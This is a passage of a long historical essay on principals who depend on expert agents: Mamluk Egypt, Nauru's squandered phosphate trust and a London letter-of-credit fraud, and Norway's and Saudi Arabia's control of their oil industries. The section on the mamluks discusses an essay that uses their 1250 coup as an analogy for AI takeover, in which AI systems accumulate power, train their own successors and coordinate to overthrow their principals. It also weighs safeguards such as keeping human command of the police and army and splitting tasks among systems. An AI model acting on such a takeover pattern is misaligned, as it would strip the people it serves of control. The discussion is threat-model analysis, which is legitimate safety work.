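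They explain this by how rulers raised armies, and argue that European kings were safer because they had to share power. Charlemagne could not collect enough tax to pay soldiers, so he required landholders to supply them. Later kings depended on barons who had their own land, horses and men and could bargain over what the king did. A sultan with an army of imported slaves needed local landowners less, so he had less reason to bargain with them. But if his soldiers turned against him, no independent group was strong enough to help him.

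Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* is an admiring but candid account of how scholars received Blaydes and Chaney's paper. The paper had 319 citations, nearly all from social scientists. Historians seem to have ignored it, probably because many of them reject "feudalism" as a label that covers societies with almost nothing in common. They would also dispute some details, such as the paper's link between the change and cavalry charges in Charlemagne's time, since these charges became important only in the late eleventh or early twelfth century. These objections weaken the explanation more than the finding, because the length of a ruler's reign can be measured without calling the society feudal.

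China is harder for the theory to explain. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* reports that Chinese emperors lasted as long as European monarchs, although China had no representative institutions. More than 80 percent of emperors had at least one son, and many could choose which son would succeed them. Among those who followed hereditary rule, fewer than 45 percent passed the throne to their eldest son.

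A clear line of succession may therefore matter more than barons. In *Storm from the Steppes*, the political scientist Daniel Smith (2025) collected data on more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799. Rulers averaged just over 15 years in office where sons normally succeeded fathers, and about six elsewhere. When everyone knows who comes next, ambitious men have less reason to fight over the throne, and a young heir can wait. Father-to-son succession was hard to maintain with armies of steppe cavalry, because soldiers who could easily change sides wanted a proven commander rather than a boy. Each step up on a three-point scale of reliance on such cavalry lowered the chance of father-to-son succession by about 30 percentage points.

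Some of the gap between 15 and six years arises because heirs tend to take power younger than generals do. A son who inherits at 20 and dies at 50 reigns for thirty years, while a general who seizes power at 45 and dies at the same age reigns for five, even if nobody threatens either of them. The categories are also rough. Daniel Smith describes the Mamluk Sultanate as having no hereditary element, which is hard to reconcile with the reigns of Qalawun's descendants. The number of sultans is uncertain too. A common count of 47 gives an average reign of 5.7 years, but Humphreys counts 61 men and one woman, which would lower the average to between four and five.

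More basically, time in office does not measure control. Childeric III reigned for eight years, longer than the average sultan, but did not govern. A ruler can stay on the throne because his servants already hold the power and have no reason to remove him.

### The mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

In *al-Mamluk Takeover* (2025), a humorous but seriously argued essay, Reed and Humzah Khan use the events of 1250 as an analogy for AI. They compare the mamluks' years of instruction with the training that developers use to make AI systems obedient. The mamluks served loyally, gained more and more of the state's power, and overthrew the old dynasty when a wartime succession had weakened it. The mamluks later took control of the supply of new mamluks, which Reed and Khan compare to AI systems building and training their own successors. Reed and Khan conclude that to overthrow its principal,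 an agent must be better at its job than anyone else and able to coordinate in a crisis, but does not need superhuman intelligence.

The history supports that conclusion but fits less well with another of Reed and Khan's lessons, that initial alignment, meaning an agent's early loyalty to its principal's aims, may not last. The Bahriyya never turned on al-Salih, who had bought and trained them, and they fought for his cause even after he died. But their loyalty was to him and to one another, and it did not pass to his successor, a son they barely knew. An AI system that served its first owner faithfully might present a similar problem when the firm was sold or the owner's children inherited it.

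Reed and Khan also claim that the old dynasty took no precautions, but they describe two. A mamluk's sons could not join the corps, and his land went back to the state when he died. These rules would have stopped a single officer from founding a powerful family, but they could not stop a thousand officers from acting together within their own lifetimes.

Armed men killed Turanshah because they had decided together that he was dangerous, and he had too few men of his own to stop them. Better accounts or a deeper knowledge of cavalry would not have saved him, just as they did not save the experienced mamluk sultans who died the same way. Secrecy did not decide the outcome either. Reed and Khan treat the hiding of the previous sultan's death as a case of servants exploiting what only they knew, but the secret held the army together until Turanshah arrived, which helped him inherit.

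One successful coup does not show how often such armies rebelled. Daniel Smith finds that states which depended on slave soldiers and hired cavalry often fell to usurpers or broke up, which suggests that Egypt was not an exception. But these soldiers were human, and they wanted wealth and feared death before anyone trained them. It is an open question whether an AI system would have comparable motives.

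Reed and Khan end by asking whether the takeover was lucky for Egypt, since the mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo rich and splendid. They quote the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought God had sent the mamluks to rescue Islam. But he was not a neutral witness, because he was a refugee in Cairo and a mamluk sultan had made him a judge. The mamluks also lived on taxes from Egyptian farmers, so they could not have let all the farmers starve. AI systems that ran their own farms and power stations would not depend on people in that way.

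Athenian citizens often knew less about their government than the slaves who worked in it, but they did their own fighting and spread their experts among many small offices. Turanshah knew a good deal about his agents but depended on them for his defence. People who lived off AI could copy some of the Athenian arrangements by keeping command of the police and the army and by giving different tasks to systems that cannot easily act together. Separate offices might divide AI systems less than they divided slaves, since many copies of one model could share the same training and faults.

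## Nauru, where a whole population lived on phosphate income

Planters and sultans were small groups who lived off much larger ones. On Nauru, a coral island of 21 square kilometres in the central Pacific, a whole people lived on income from phosphate, a rock used as fertiliser, which foreigners mined. According to the economist Helen Hughes's *From Riches to Rags* (2004), high prices in the mid-1970s gave the island an income per head of $50,000, second only to Saudi Arabia's. The Nauruans knew the phosphate would run out, so they put part of the money into a trust whose investments were meant to support them afterwards. By 2004 receivers had taken the trust's most valuable buildings, and the government owed its workers months of pay.

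### Who did the work

Mining began in 1906, when Nauru was a German colony, and the company brought in labourers from China and from the Gilbert and Ellice Islands (now Kiribati and Tuvalu). After the First World War, Britain, Australia and New Zealand took over the mine and ran it through the British Phosphate Commissioners, who sold the phosphate to farmers in the three countries for less than the world price. The anthropologist Nancy Pollock (2014), in *Nauru Phosphate History and the Resource Curse Narrative*, reports that a landowner received two pence a ton in 1922 and four in 1927. The mine also destroyed the coconut and pandanus trees that had fed the landowner's family, so the family spent the money on rice and tinned meat from the company's store.

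According to Hughes, in 1963 about 2,000 Chinese and Pacific island workers mined the phosphate, a small group of Britons, Australians and New Zealanders managed the mine and the island, and Nauruans staffed the local government. This pattern continued after independence. At the end of the 1990s the government employed 1,600 people, most of them Nauruan, while about 2,000 immigrants worked in phosphate. Nauruans had mostly avoided mining, but many still worked in government jobs that phosphate paid for.

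Some Nauruans remember having no job. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Nauru scrambles as Australia closes island's detention center*, one man recalled that he and his friends gambled and flew to Australia and Fiji. When they ran out of money, they "just waited for the next royalty check". These recollections date from after the collapse and don't show how many Nauruans lived like this.

Few Nauruans had the training to run a mine or a fund. The island had primary schools, but Pollock writes that the colonial authorities kept Nauruans out of every management post. Hughes writes that Australian officials did little to prepare them to manage their own affairs. Scholarships to Australian boarding schools and universities were available only in the five years before independence in 1968. There were also few people to train. In the Second World War the Japanese shipped 1,200 Nauruans to Truk,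 another Pacific island, and only 737 survived. At independence there were about 3,000 Nauruans.

### How the Nauruans won the mine

This small group nevertheless outnegotiated three governments. In 1962 their leader, Hammer de Roburt, asked Australia's trade union federation to help raise the wages of local government workers, and then to help with the phosphate price. Hughes negotiated for the Nauruans without pay. In 1963 the price rose from about 10 shillings a ton to the world price of about 30, and the extra income went to Nauruans, mainly through trust funds. Their negotiators in Canberra could talk freely with the island because nobody on the other side had learnt Nauruan.

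The United Nations, which supervised Australia's rule, also took the Nauruans' side. In his foreword to Viviani's *Nauru* (1970), the historian H. E. Maude compares them with the people of Ocean Island, their nearest neighbours, who also had phosphate but no such protector. In 1967 the Nauruans received $4.50 a ton and the Ocean Islanders 70 cents.

The Nauruans still could not see the accounts. When the United Nations asked for them, the Commissioners' representative replied that phosphate had no world price and that the details of the business were confidential. According to Hughes, the Nauruans decided to take over the mine because of this secrecy. By 1971 the new republic had bought the mining equipment for A$21 million.

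The Nauruans could check the value of their phosphate against world prices, which the Commissioners could not alter, and they had hired people who knew how to use those prices. They would find it harder to judge their investments, such as an office tower in Melbourne, because buildings are not interchangeable like tons of good phosphate and have no list price.

### The rules of the trust

Colonial officials had been saving part of the Nauruans' phosphate income for them since 1921, because they thought people unfamiliar with money should not have all of it to spend. Pollock finds that Australian accountants invested these savings badly. The accounts were so obscure that neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations could work out the true financial position.

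The *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust Ordinance 1968* created a trust with much better rules. Nauru's elected council appointed two of the four trustees, Australia's Governor-General appointed one, and the island's Australian Administrator appointed the fourth, who had to be an actuary or an experienced investor and needed the council's approval. The trustees could freely buy Australian government bonds but needed official permission for most other investments. An auditor could see every document, and the island's legislature received a report each year. One of the trust's funds could not be spent until the phosphate was nearly gone. Another belonged to the landowners, who would receive interest from 1995.

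Many of these checks depended on Australian officials, who lost their role at independence. Nauru's ministers gained control, and the trustees became answerable to politicians who had their own uses for the money. A later note in a companion law, the *Nauru Phosphate Royalties (Payment and Investment) Act 1968*, transfers the elected council's powers to the republic and its cabinet. A 1986 ruling held that the trust's money was government money, which the trustees could not pay out without the government's authority. The Supreme Court of Nauru discussed that ruling in 2007, in a case about a president who had ordered the early payment of $5 million to one landowner in 1994. The court found the order lawful because parliament had given presidents this power over the shares of old people without close heirs.

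At the start, Ken Walker of the Sydney firm Philip Shrapnel & Co advised Nauru and helped invest its savings in financial markets and in property such as Nauru House, a 51-storey tower in Melbourne. Hughes had helped to find the firm and plan the building, so she is not a neutral judge of this period. It is less clear who chose many of the later investments, but a court case describes one of them in detail.

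### A fraud in London

By 1991, after a few poor years, the trust's managers were looking for better returns, according to *The Powles affair*, a history by the Australian law firm involved, Allens (then Allen Allen & Hemsley). A company named Linpar offered to buy letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, and resell them quickly at a profit. Adrian Powles, the partner in charge of the law firm's London office, recommended Linpar on the firm's letterhead. Two days before Christmas, the trust sent US$8.7 million to buy a letter of credit with a face value of US$10 million.

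The High Court of Australia's *McCann v Switzerland Insurance Australia Limited* (2000) describes what happened to the money. The market did not exist, though Powles believed it did. He had opened an account without his partners' knowledge, and the trust paid into it thinking it was the firm's trust account. He set aside US$150,000 for secret commissions to himself and others. He sent the remaining US$8.55 million to a man whose credentials he had not checked, received no security in return, and lost it through the Swiss banking system. In January he faxed the trust to say that the purchase had gone through. The Chief Justice agreed with a lower court that Powles's conduct was "obviously dishonest and probably fraudulent".

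According to the firm's history, the trust sent more than US$60 million and took ten months to realise that something was wrong. It sued the firm, which settled. The International Chamber of Commerce's *2001 LC Case Summaries* (2001) reports that the trust recovered the first US$8.7 million. Powles went to prison for taking other clients' money, but British fraud investigators could not establish that a crime had occurred in the Nauru case. Allens suggests that Nauru's government had been negligent too, but Allens is not a neutral source, since Nauru had sued it.

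The trust lacked both the knowledge to judge this investment and independent records of it. Someone who knew banking would have asked why a sound promise of US$10 million was on sale for US$8.7 million, which offered a quick gain of 15 percent. The Bank of England had already warned that no such market existed. The trust also relied on Powles for news of the purchase. The trustees could have called another partner in the firm without understanding letters of credit, and the call would probably have exposed the secret account.

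### A musical and a mortgage

Other losses came from bad judgement. The trust put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed after five weeks, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Corruption, poor investing have bankrupted Nauru* (2004). Anyone could see from the closure that the show had failed, so the trust's main problem here was a lack of knowledge. Much of the trust's wealth was in property in Melbourne, Sydney, Honolulu and the mainland United States, which was slow to sell but easy to borrow against.

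The government had good reason to want a loan. Hughes's table of exports shows that a fifth of all phosphate revenue from 1968 to 2001 came in 1974 and 1975. By 1991, annual revenue was about a tenth of its 1975 level, after adjusting for inflation. A report listed by SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment programme, finds that neither the government nor the mine cut its spending to match, and that they used up the trust's reserves instead. It also describes "apparent gross mismanagement" of the trust's investments.

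In 1998 Nauru mortgaged its Australian properties to General Electric for US$160 million. It agreed to pay 8.985 percent interest, or about US$14 million a year, and to give General Electric a fifth of any increase in the properties' value. Nauru's phosphate exports that year earned about US$21 million, based on the tonnage and price in Hughes's table. The buildings also brought in rent, but the country was borrowing heavily just as its main income ran out. It defaulted in January 2004, and General Electric sent in receivers to sell three hotels, a shopping centre and Nauru House.

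Ignorance explains the London fraud better than it explains the mortgage, because ministers could probably see that they were spending savings. But they had to pay wages now and would only have to replace the phosphate income later. Citizens had some power to replace their agents by voting a government out, but they had no reliable figures for what remained in the trust, and each family had more to gain from a secure public job than from a slightly larger national fund. Voters did remove an old guard of politicians in 2004, after most of the money had gone.

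Some of the losses may also have involved corruption, though the claims reported here are allegations rather than findings. A government spokeswoman told the Star-Bulletin that she would not deny "corruption and bad management". RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, reported that a parliamentary committee was seeking evidence about the General Electric loan, sales of Nauru's assets and questionable loans by the trust.

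### Counting what was left

There is no agreed figure for the trust's peak value. Hughes told the Star-Bulletin that Nauru had "blown close to $2 billion", but this seems to be her estimate of what the country could have saved rather than a figure from the trust's accounts. She started with phosphate exports of A$3.6 billion between 1968 and 2001, in 2000 prices, and subtracted 30 percent for production costs and 20 percent for consumption, which left A$1.8 billion. The 20 percent for consumption comes to about A$21 million a year for all household and government spending, or roughly A$2,600 per person, so Nauruans would have had to live frugally through the boom to save that much.

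Hughes also calculates that these savings would have grown to more than A$8 billion at "a conservative 7% a year". Her export figures already allow for inflation, so this assumes a return of 7 percent above inflation, which is not conservative. At half that rate, the savings would have reached a little under A$4 billion. Either sum is far larger than the A$30 million, at best, that she estimated Nauru had left.

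The landowners could not find out how much of their own fund was left. Pollock describes about 6,000 people making plans for payments they expected in the mid-1990s, and a protest in 1993 when successive governments could not tell them the amount. In *Amwano v Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust* (2007), landowners sued in the Supreme Court of Nauru for their statements and interest. The trust admitted that it had paid them nothing for any year after June 2001 and said the government owed it money. It had never produced a final statement for 2002 or any later year, and its chairperson told the court that the accounts held money but she could not say how much.

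Three former trustees, one of whom had also been finance minister, testified that the trust had properly authorised a payment of $14.2 million in 2002. The judge thought them honest but mistaken, "perhaps through lack of understanding of the legal requirements". They had relied on a draft statement, and the cabinet had never formally approved the property sale needed to raise the full amount. The judge declared that the trust had to issue the missing statements, but saw no point in ordering payment before establishing what the trust could afford.

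The Republic of Nauru's *RONWAN Consolidation Act 2014* (2014) provided for paying out the landowners' fund and closing the trust. It also released trustees, staff, agents and members of parliament from liability for negligence, recklessness and past breaches of trust, except in cases of fraud. In the audit calculation, this release makes L, the loss an agent suffers when caught, close to zero for carelessness. The Government of Nauru (2020) put the landowners' total balance at $115 million and was still setting aside $5.8 million of other money to help the trust pay it.

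### Three explanations

Pollock calls Nauru a case of the "resource curse", the disputed claim that resource income tends to worsen a country's growth or government, but she traces the curse to colonial rule. The new state inherited accounts it could not untangle and a population that colonial rulers had not allowed to manage anything. This explains much about Nauru in 1968, but less about later decades, when Nauruans had had time to gain experience. A student who went to Australia on a scholarship at 15 in 1965 would have been 41 when the trust sent its money to Powles.

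A tiny country also has trouble finding enough qualified people, however good its schools are. Nauru needed trustees, auditors, ministers and an opposition able to question them, all from a population smaller than many towns. Norway can choose its oil fund's managers from millions of people. Still, in 1963 the Nauruans made up for their lack of experts by hiring good ones and comparing the phosphate price with the world price. They could also have had someone compare the trust's returns with those of an ordinary fund.

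Hughes puts more weight on what politicians gained. A seat in parliament brought prestige and financial opportunities, and public employment peaked just as mining was clearly ending. She believes the basic mistake was putting the money in common funds that politicians could reach, and in 2004 she proposed dividing what remained among families. She accepts that some would have wasted their share. Many samurai families lost their bonds in speculation after a similar change. But Powles and Linpar could not have taken US$60 million in one scheme if a thousand households had each managed their own share.

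The lack of financial experience best explains the London fraud, while politicians' incentives better explain the overspending. Either could have caused the missing accounts, since few people could prepare them and anyone who had misused the money would have benefited from the delay.

### A fund shared with donors

Nauru's parliament passed a law in 2012 to create a new fund, which opened in November 2015 with Australia as a partner. The Nauru Trust Fund's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) describes how it works. Nauru's finance minister chairs a committee on which every donor has a seat, and Nauru pays in part of its revenue each year. An international accounting firm keeps the books, and the consultancy Mercer manages the investments. An independent auditor checks the annual accounts, which anyone can read online. A consultant who also reviews other Pacific funds sends the committee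 information every month. The fund's investment policy rules out borrowing. The fund probably won't start paying the government until sometime between 2033 and 2035.

These rules address most of the ways Nauru lost its earlier savings. A scheme like Linpar's would have to convince professional investors, and a government short of cash could not use the fund to pay wages without the committee's agreement. The government's accounts show why separate records matter. The Government of Nauru did not send its *Financial Statements* (2021) for 2018–19 to the auditor until March 2021, and it warned in them that earlier balances were unreliable and that officials had not found every anomaly.

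The Nauru Trust Fund's *Meeting Minutes Summary Outcome* (2025) covers the committee's thirty-sixth meeting, held in Nauru in May 2025 before an audience that included church leaders and school students. In one hour the committee endorsed the accountants' figures, the consultant's paper and Mercer's report. It also approved the engagement of the accountants and the auditor, and chose Deloitte for an independent evaluation. The minutes are only a summary, but they suggest the committee mostly accepts its experts' work, which may be reasonable when the experts check one another.

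The committee was also dealing with the withdrawal of Taiwan, a donor that had helped guard the fund, because of a foreign policy decision. *Nauru National Study* (Abe and Freeman, 2024) notes that Nauru had switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in January 2024.

Nauru gained good records and expert help, but it now shares the power to direct the fund with donors. Like an English strict settlement, the arrangement protects the capital by limiting what its current holder can do. But a family usually wrote its own settlement, whereas the donors have interests that differ from Nauru's. Australia pays Nauru to hold asylum seekers and has supplied staff for senior posts in Nauru's finance ministry. *Nauru Public Sector Management Review* (Uluinaceva, 2018), a review for the Australian government, suggested making future payments into the fund conditional on financial reforms. If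 Nauru disagrees with a donor, the two governments must settle the dispute themselves, because the fund's rules keep such disputes out of court.

The Nauruans have had foreign trustees before, and in 1963 those trustees were selling phosphate to Australian farmers at a third of the world price. The new arrangement is safer mainly because several governments share control and the accounts are public, so it does not depend on any one government being generous.

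The fund has also been growing while the economy has done well. Howes and Surandiran (2021), in *Nauru*, report that income per head rose almost fivefold after 2007 and that Nauru became a high-income country again. But Abe and Freeman find that the country still relies heavily on fishing licences, aid and the Australian asylum centre. Most Nauruans could therefore lose much of their income through decisions made abroad.

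People who live off AI might protect their savings with a fund like Nauru's. But Nauru could draw on experts from countries where people still spent their careers in finance. If AI systems did that work everywhere, outside trustees might know no more about finance than the people they were meant to protect.

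## Saudi Arabia and Norway as owners of oil

Nauru hired foreign experts because it had too few people to train its own. Norway and Saudi Arabia also at first owned a resource that only foreigners knew how to extract, but they were large enough to train specialists. In both countries, a national company eventually took over the work. The two countries differ more in what the rest of the population did. Most Norwegians went on working outside the oil industry and paying tax, while for decades most Saudis with jobs worked for the state.

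### Norway's three bodies

Norway had no oil industry in October 1962, when the American company Phillips asked for permission to explore off its coast. *A Short History of the Norwegian Oil Industry* (Ryggvik, 2015) describes the early terms as generous to foreigners. Royalties were lower than the companies had expected, and in the first round of licences, in 1965, Norwegian firms got only small minority shares. After Phillips found the giant Ekofisk field in 1969, politicians of all parties agreed that Norwegians should play a larger part.

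From October 1970 the Norwegian government secretly bought shares in Norsk Hydro, an industrial conglomerate, to bring the state's holding above 50 percent. Arve Johnsen had been a sales chief at Hydro before he became second-in-command at the Ministry of Industry in 1971. He and his allies wanted a new company instead. Ryggvik writes that they thought Hydro would be too hard to direct, because a new owner would not change the loyalties and habits of the people inside it.

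Norway's parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, in June 1972 as part of a wider division of labour, which Heum (2008) explains in *Local Content Development*. A ministry made policy and awarded licences, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate regulated the industry and gave technical advice, and Statoil looked for oil and sold it. A minister who doubted an oil company's claims could therefore ask the Directorate's engineers, who did not work for an oil company. In *Norway's Evolving Champion*, Thurber and Istad give much of the credit for Norway's control of the industry to civil servants who deliberately built up their own knowledge of petroleum.

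### Learning from Esso and Mobil

At first Statoil could not drill a well. Meland's *Partnerships for the future* describes how it learned. The American company Esso offered to take Statoil's staff into its own organisation and hand over responsibility as they became qualified. In July 1975 Statoil drilled its first well, which was dry. Esso was officially assisting, but it really did the job. The next year Statoil drilled a well on its own account and found oil.

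Statfjord, one of the world's largest offshore fields, was a much bigger task. Statoil owned half of the licence and Mobil, another American company, only 15 percent, but Mobil was the operator, the company that runs a field for all its owners. The licence let Statoil place a reasonable number of employees alongside Mobil's and gave it a chance to take over as operator after ten years. Statoil sent people to Mobil's research centre in Dallas and its exploration group in London, and asked that its engineers in Mobil's Stavanger office get challenging assignments. The largest number joined the teams that built the platforms. They reported to Mobil, but Statoil could require them to share any information it wanted. They thus gave Statoil both the knowledge to judge the work and a source of information that Mobil did not control. Statoil's "shadow organisation" for the field grew from a couple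 of hundred people to almost a thousand.

Mobil had little commercial reason to train its successor. Heum points out that other oil regions were shutting out the big international companies in the 1970s, so they accepted strict terms to get into Norway. The tax system also made these terms cheap to meet. By the early 1980s Norway took 85 percent of each extra krone of profit. If a company spent 100 kroner more on training Norwegians or on a local supplier, its tax bill fell by 85 kroner, so the company bore only 15 kroner of the cost and the state bore the rest in lost revenue. Ryggvik adds that from the licensing round announced in 1978, companies also had to promise to take on at least half of the research and training connected with developing a field.

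Norwegians also had related industrial experience to build on. In the mid-1960s their ships made up more than a tenth of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, and almost every coastal town had a shipyard. Firms that had built hydroelectric dams turned to building concrete legs for oil platforms. Heum calls it a "huge exaggeration" that Norway developed its offshore skills from scratch. Heum adds that the industry was still learning how to work in deep, rough water, which gave newcomers a chance.

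### An unread letter and an expensive one

Two disputes in 1976 show how well this system worked when the companies and the state disagreed or failed to talk. Lavik's *Keeping parliament informed* describes the first. Statfjord was the first Norwegian field whose progress the public could follow, because parliament demanded detailed reports over the protests of the foreign companies. On 16 June parliament approved the field's development plan. In August its industry committee heard new cost estimates, and angry members said they would have rejected the plan if they had known about them. The industry minister, Bjartmar Gjerde, said he had not known either. Mobil's executives then fetched from their office a copy of a letter containing the figures, which they had sent to his ministry in early June.

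Gjerde telephoned an official and told him to find the ministry's post log, even if he had to break open the cupboard that held it. The log confirmed that the letter had arrived before the vote. The operator had reported honestly, but nobody on the principal's own staff had noticed what the report meant. Parliament treated the failure as very serious. Gjerde apologised, and the government made the matter a question of confidence and survived by two votes. This gave the officials who had watched it happen a strong reason to read their post.

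The other dispute began that November with a letter from the Petroleum Directorate to Statoil and Mobil. According to Meland's *Letter from the NPD*, the companies planned to put wells, processing equipment and beds for 200 people on a single platform, Statfjord B. The directorate judged the total risk too high and ordered a separate platform for the living quarters. Mobil's head office in New York refused any compromise because it feared other countries would copy the rule. Mobil offered to give up its role as operator of the platform. Statoil looked for a replacement, but none of the other partners would take the job unless the owners redistributed their shares.

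Mobil and Esso eventually persuaded Statoil that two platforms linked by a bridge would have technical problems of their own. In December 1977 the directorate accepted a single platform with a capacity of 180,000 barrels a day instead of 300,000. It would have open decks to reduce the risk of explosion and an extra firewall around the living quarters. The project had lost a year, and Statoil's deputy chief executive complained that each word of the letter had cost 25 million kroner. Oil prices later rose so much, however, that a former colleague thought the delay had made money.

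The directorate knew enough to recognise a danger that both companies had accepted, and it had the authority to stop the work. But it did not get the separate living quarters it had ordered, because in 1977 Norway had nobody else who could readily do Mobil's job.

### Replacing Mobil

By 1984, Statoil was asking to become the operator of Statfjord, and Mobil told politicians that Statoil was not skilled enough. Johnsen had prepared for this argument. Statoil had trained people inside Mobil and had become the operator of another large field, Gullfaks, with Exxon as its technical assistant.

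*Changing the operator* (Lavik 2019) calls the transfer of the operator role from Mobil to Statoil one of the biggest controversies in Norwegian oil policy. The prime minister, the finance minister and the petroleum minister all opposed it. When parliament's industry committee asked both companies for their arguments, Mobil spent its time attacking Statoil. This annoyed so many members that the committee's chair thought the change already had a majority. Two of the governing parties were ready to vote with the opposition, so the government gave way. Statoil took over on 1 January 1987, and Lavik, who had worked for Statoil, describes the handover as painless.

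The handover of the Statfjord field from Mobil to Statoil was easier because most of the staff did not change. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Statfjord organisation in the early 1980s* (2019) reports that 95 percent of the workforce was Norwegian by 1983, and that the few remaining foreigners were mostly managers. The museum's *Mobil establishes Statfjord division* (2019) reports that the field became a separate division in 1985, with managers from both companies, and that its roughly 1,800 people were due to move to Statoil together. Norway therefore kept the people who knew the field when it replaced the firm. An owner who wanted to dismiss an AI system might find nobody who knew the work, because no one would have been doing it alongside the AI.

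Statoil had meanwhile become a problem as the state's agent because it controlled so much oil income. The Conservatives promised in the 1981 election to reduce its power, and from 1985 the state held many of its stakes in oil fields directly, so the money from them no longer passed through the company. Heum thinks competition from Norsk Hydro and a private Norwegian company, Saga, had helped, because politicians could hear three accounts of what was good for the country. By 2007 Statoil had absorbed the oil businesses of both, and he worried that few other voices remained in the industry.

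Other governments have tried to copy the three-way split, with mixed success. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* compares ten oil countries and concludes that an oil sector can succeed without separation. Separation has worked where officials were capable and political parties competed. Where officials lacked the skill, a country might do better to keep the functions together until they acquired it. A regulator probably adds little if it knows no more than the company it regulates. The published version of Thurber and Istad's study, *Norway's evolving champion* (2011), cites Angola, which built a productive oil industry with almost no formal separation.

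### The rules of the oil fund

Norway's oil income could still have been lost, as Nauru's phosphate money was. *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, sets out the simple rules that have governed Norway's oil income since 2001. The state's entire net cash flow from petroleum goes into the Government Pension Fund Global. Money can leave the fund only for the national budget, and only if parliament votes for it. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected return above inflation.

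If the fund is worth F, earns a real return *r* and pays out a share *s* each year, then a year later, leaving aside new oil money, it is worth

F × (1 + *r* − *s*).

If the government spends only the fund's real return each year, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. If the return is 3 percent and the government spends 4 percent, the fund loses about 1 percent of its real value each year and halves in roughly 70 years, though no single budget would look reckless. Norway's finance ministry assumed a return of 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the figure to 3 percent from the 2018 budget, which reduced what politicians could spend under their own rule.

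The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Three percent of that is about 660 billion kroner a year, slightly less than the 670 billion by which the fund's value had fallen in the previous three months. The rule uses a long-run average because a government that spent whatever the fund had recently earned would have to change its budget sharply from year to year.

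The arrangement also makes the manager easy to judge. The finance ministry chooses a benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds that shows what the fund would earn if it bought the market in fixed proportions. The central bank then invests the money and makes its own decisions about individual companies. In *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the ministry calculates that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the index. Only about 3 percent comes from the manager's skill or luck. A member of parliament who could not value a single company can still compare the fund's return with the index, much as a planter in Britain could compare his sugar crop with his neighbours'. Politicians themselves make the most important decision, which is how much to hold in shares.

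The rules depend on voters accepting them. The IMF put Norway's fund at about 490 percent of the mainland economy's annual output in 2024, so a party that wanted to buy an election would have the money. Parliament could change the law, but so far it has largely resisted doing so.

Norwegians also never came to live mainly on oil. Heum estimates that firms supplying the oil industry accounted for 3.5 percent of Norwegian employment, and about 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, mostly taxes. A Norwegian voter pays for the government and often deals with it at work, as an employee, an employer or an official. Norway is the best comparison for the idle owners of earlier centuries because its people had a large unearned income but kept their jobs. But the comparison cannot show how well they would have controlled the fund if they had stopped working.

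### Aramco becomes Saudi

Saudi Arabia had a far less developed state than Norway when its search for oil began. In 1933 King Abdulaziz, who had united the country only the year before, let Standard Oil of California search for oil, and in 1938 the company found it in commercial amounts. Four American companies eventually shared the venture, which became known as Aramco. It ran the oilfields and built roads, schools and hospitals around them because the government could not yet do so.

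In 1950 the king got half of Aramco's profits. This was a better deal than a fixed royalty on each barrel, but a share of profits was harder to check, especially since Aramco sold its oil to the American companies that owned it. The kingdom needed people who could question the figures. One of the first was Abdullah Tariki, who had studied geology in Texas. He challenged Aramco's prices in the 1950s and became the first Saudi oil minister in 1960.

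His successor, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, preferred to buy the company gradually rather than seize it. The state acquired 25 percent in 1973, 60 percent in 1974 and the rest by 1980. The Americans continued to supply managers and technicians under contract, and they still ran the company long after the state became its owner.

Aramco began training Saudis in the 1940s, but it took decades to produce a Saudi chief executive. Ali al-Naimi joined as an office boy in 1947. The company later paid for him to study geology at two American universities, and he rose through technical and managerial jobs to become its first Saudi president in 1984. In 1988 he became chief executive of the new state company, Saudi Aramco. Norway took 22 years to go from issuing its first licences to running the Statfjord oil field, but it had engineers and shipbuilders from the start. Both countries kept their foreign teachers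 until they had people to replace them.

The political scientist Steffen Hertog has argued that Aramco was one of several well-run state firms in Gulf countries whose ministries were often slow and overstaffed. On his account, rulers protected these firms from the rest of the state, so the firms could hire on merit, pay competitive salaries and pursue profit. Their managers answered to a few people at the top. Other public bodies mainly distributed jobs and favours. Rulers can evidently use some public bodies to win political support and others to get results.

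This helped the king as a principal, but ordinary Saudis, who received a large part of the oil income, had little control over the company that earned it. Aramco published no full accounts between its nationalisation and 2019, when it wanted to sell bonds and then a small share of itself to investors. Saudi Arabia has an appointed consultative assembly but no elected parliament that could have threatened a minister over an unread letter.

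### Jobs from the state

Much of that income reached them as salaries. Chirkova (2017), in *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies*, cites a World Bank estimate that up to 80 percent of Gulf citizens worked in the public sector in the 1990s. She describes this hiring as a politically attractive way to distribute resource income. Government jobs were secure and usually paid more than private ones. Private employers preferred foreigners, who accepted lower wages and could not easily change employer. In the 2022 census, 13.4 million of Saudi Arabia's 32.2 million residents were foreign.

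Many Saudi teachers, doctors and engineers in public jobs did demanding work. But people learn less in a job that exists mainly to give them an income than in one where mistakes matter. The bannermen who translated Chinese documents into Manchu had the same problem. Saudi Arabia could have a highly skilled oil company and a population with little practice in running private businesses, because neither needed the other much.

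Since 2011 the Saudi government has set quotas for the employment of Saudis in private firms, and in 2016 it announced Vision 2030, a plan to reduce the country's dependence on oil. Women gained the right to drive in 2018, and the share of women in the labour force roughly doubled within a few years. By the mid-2020s well over two million Saudis had private jobs. The government also introduced a 5 percent value added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but it still does not tax wages.

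Saudi Arabia began these reforms while it had plenty of oil, which shows that a state with resource income can still have an interest in whether its people can work. But the government acted largely because oil prices can fall and oil demand may not last.

### Does resource income slow growth?

The resource curse, which Pollock saw in Nauru, is a claim about resource-rich countries in general, of which Norway and Saudi Arabia are only two. The economist Richard Auty introduced the term in 1993. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner then gave it statistical support. They found that among 95 developing countries, those with large resource exports relative to their economies grew more slowly between 1970 and 1990.

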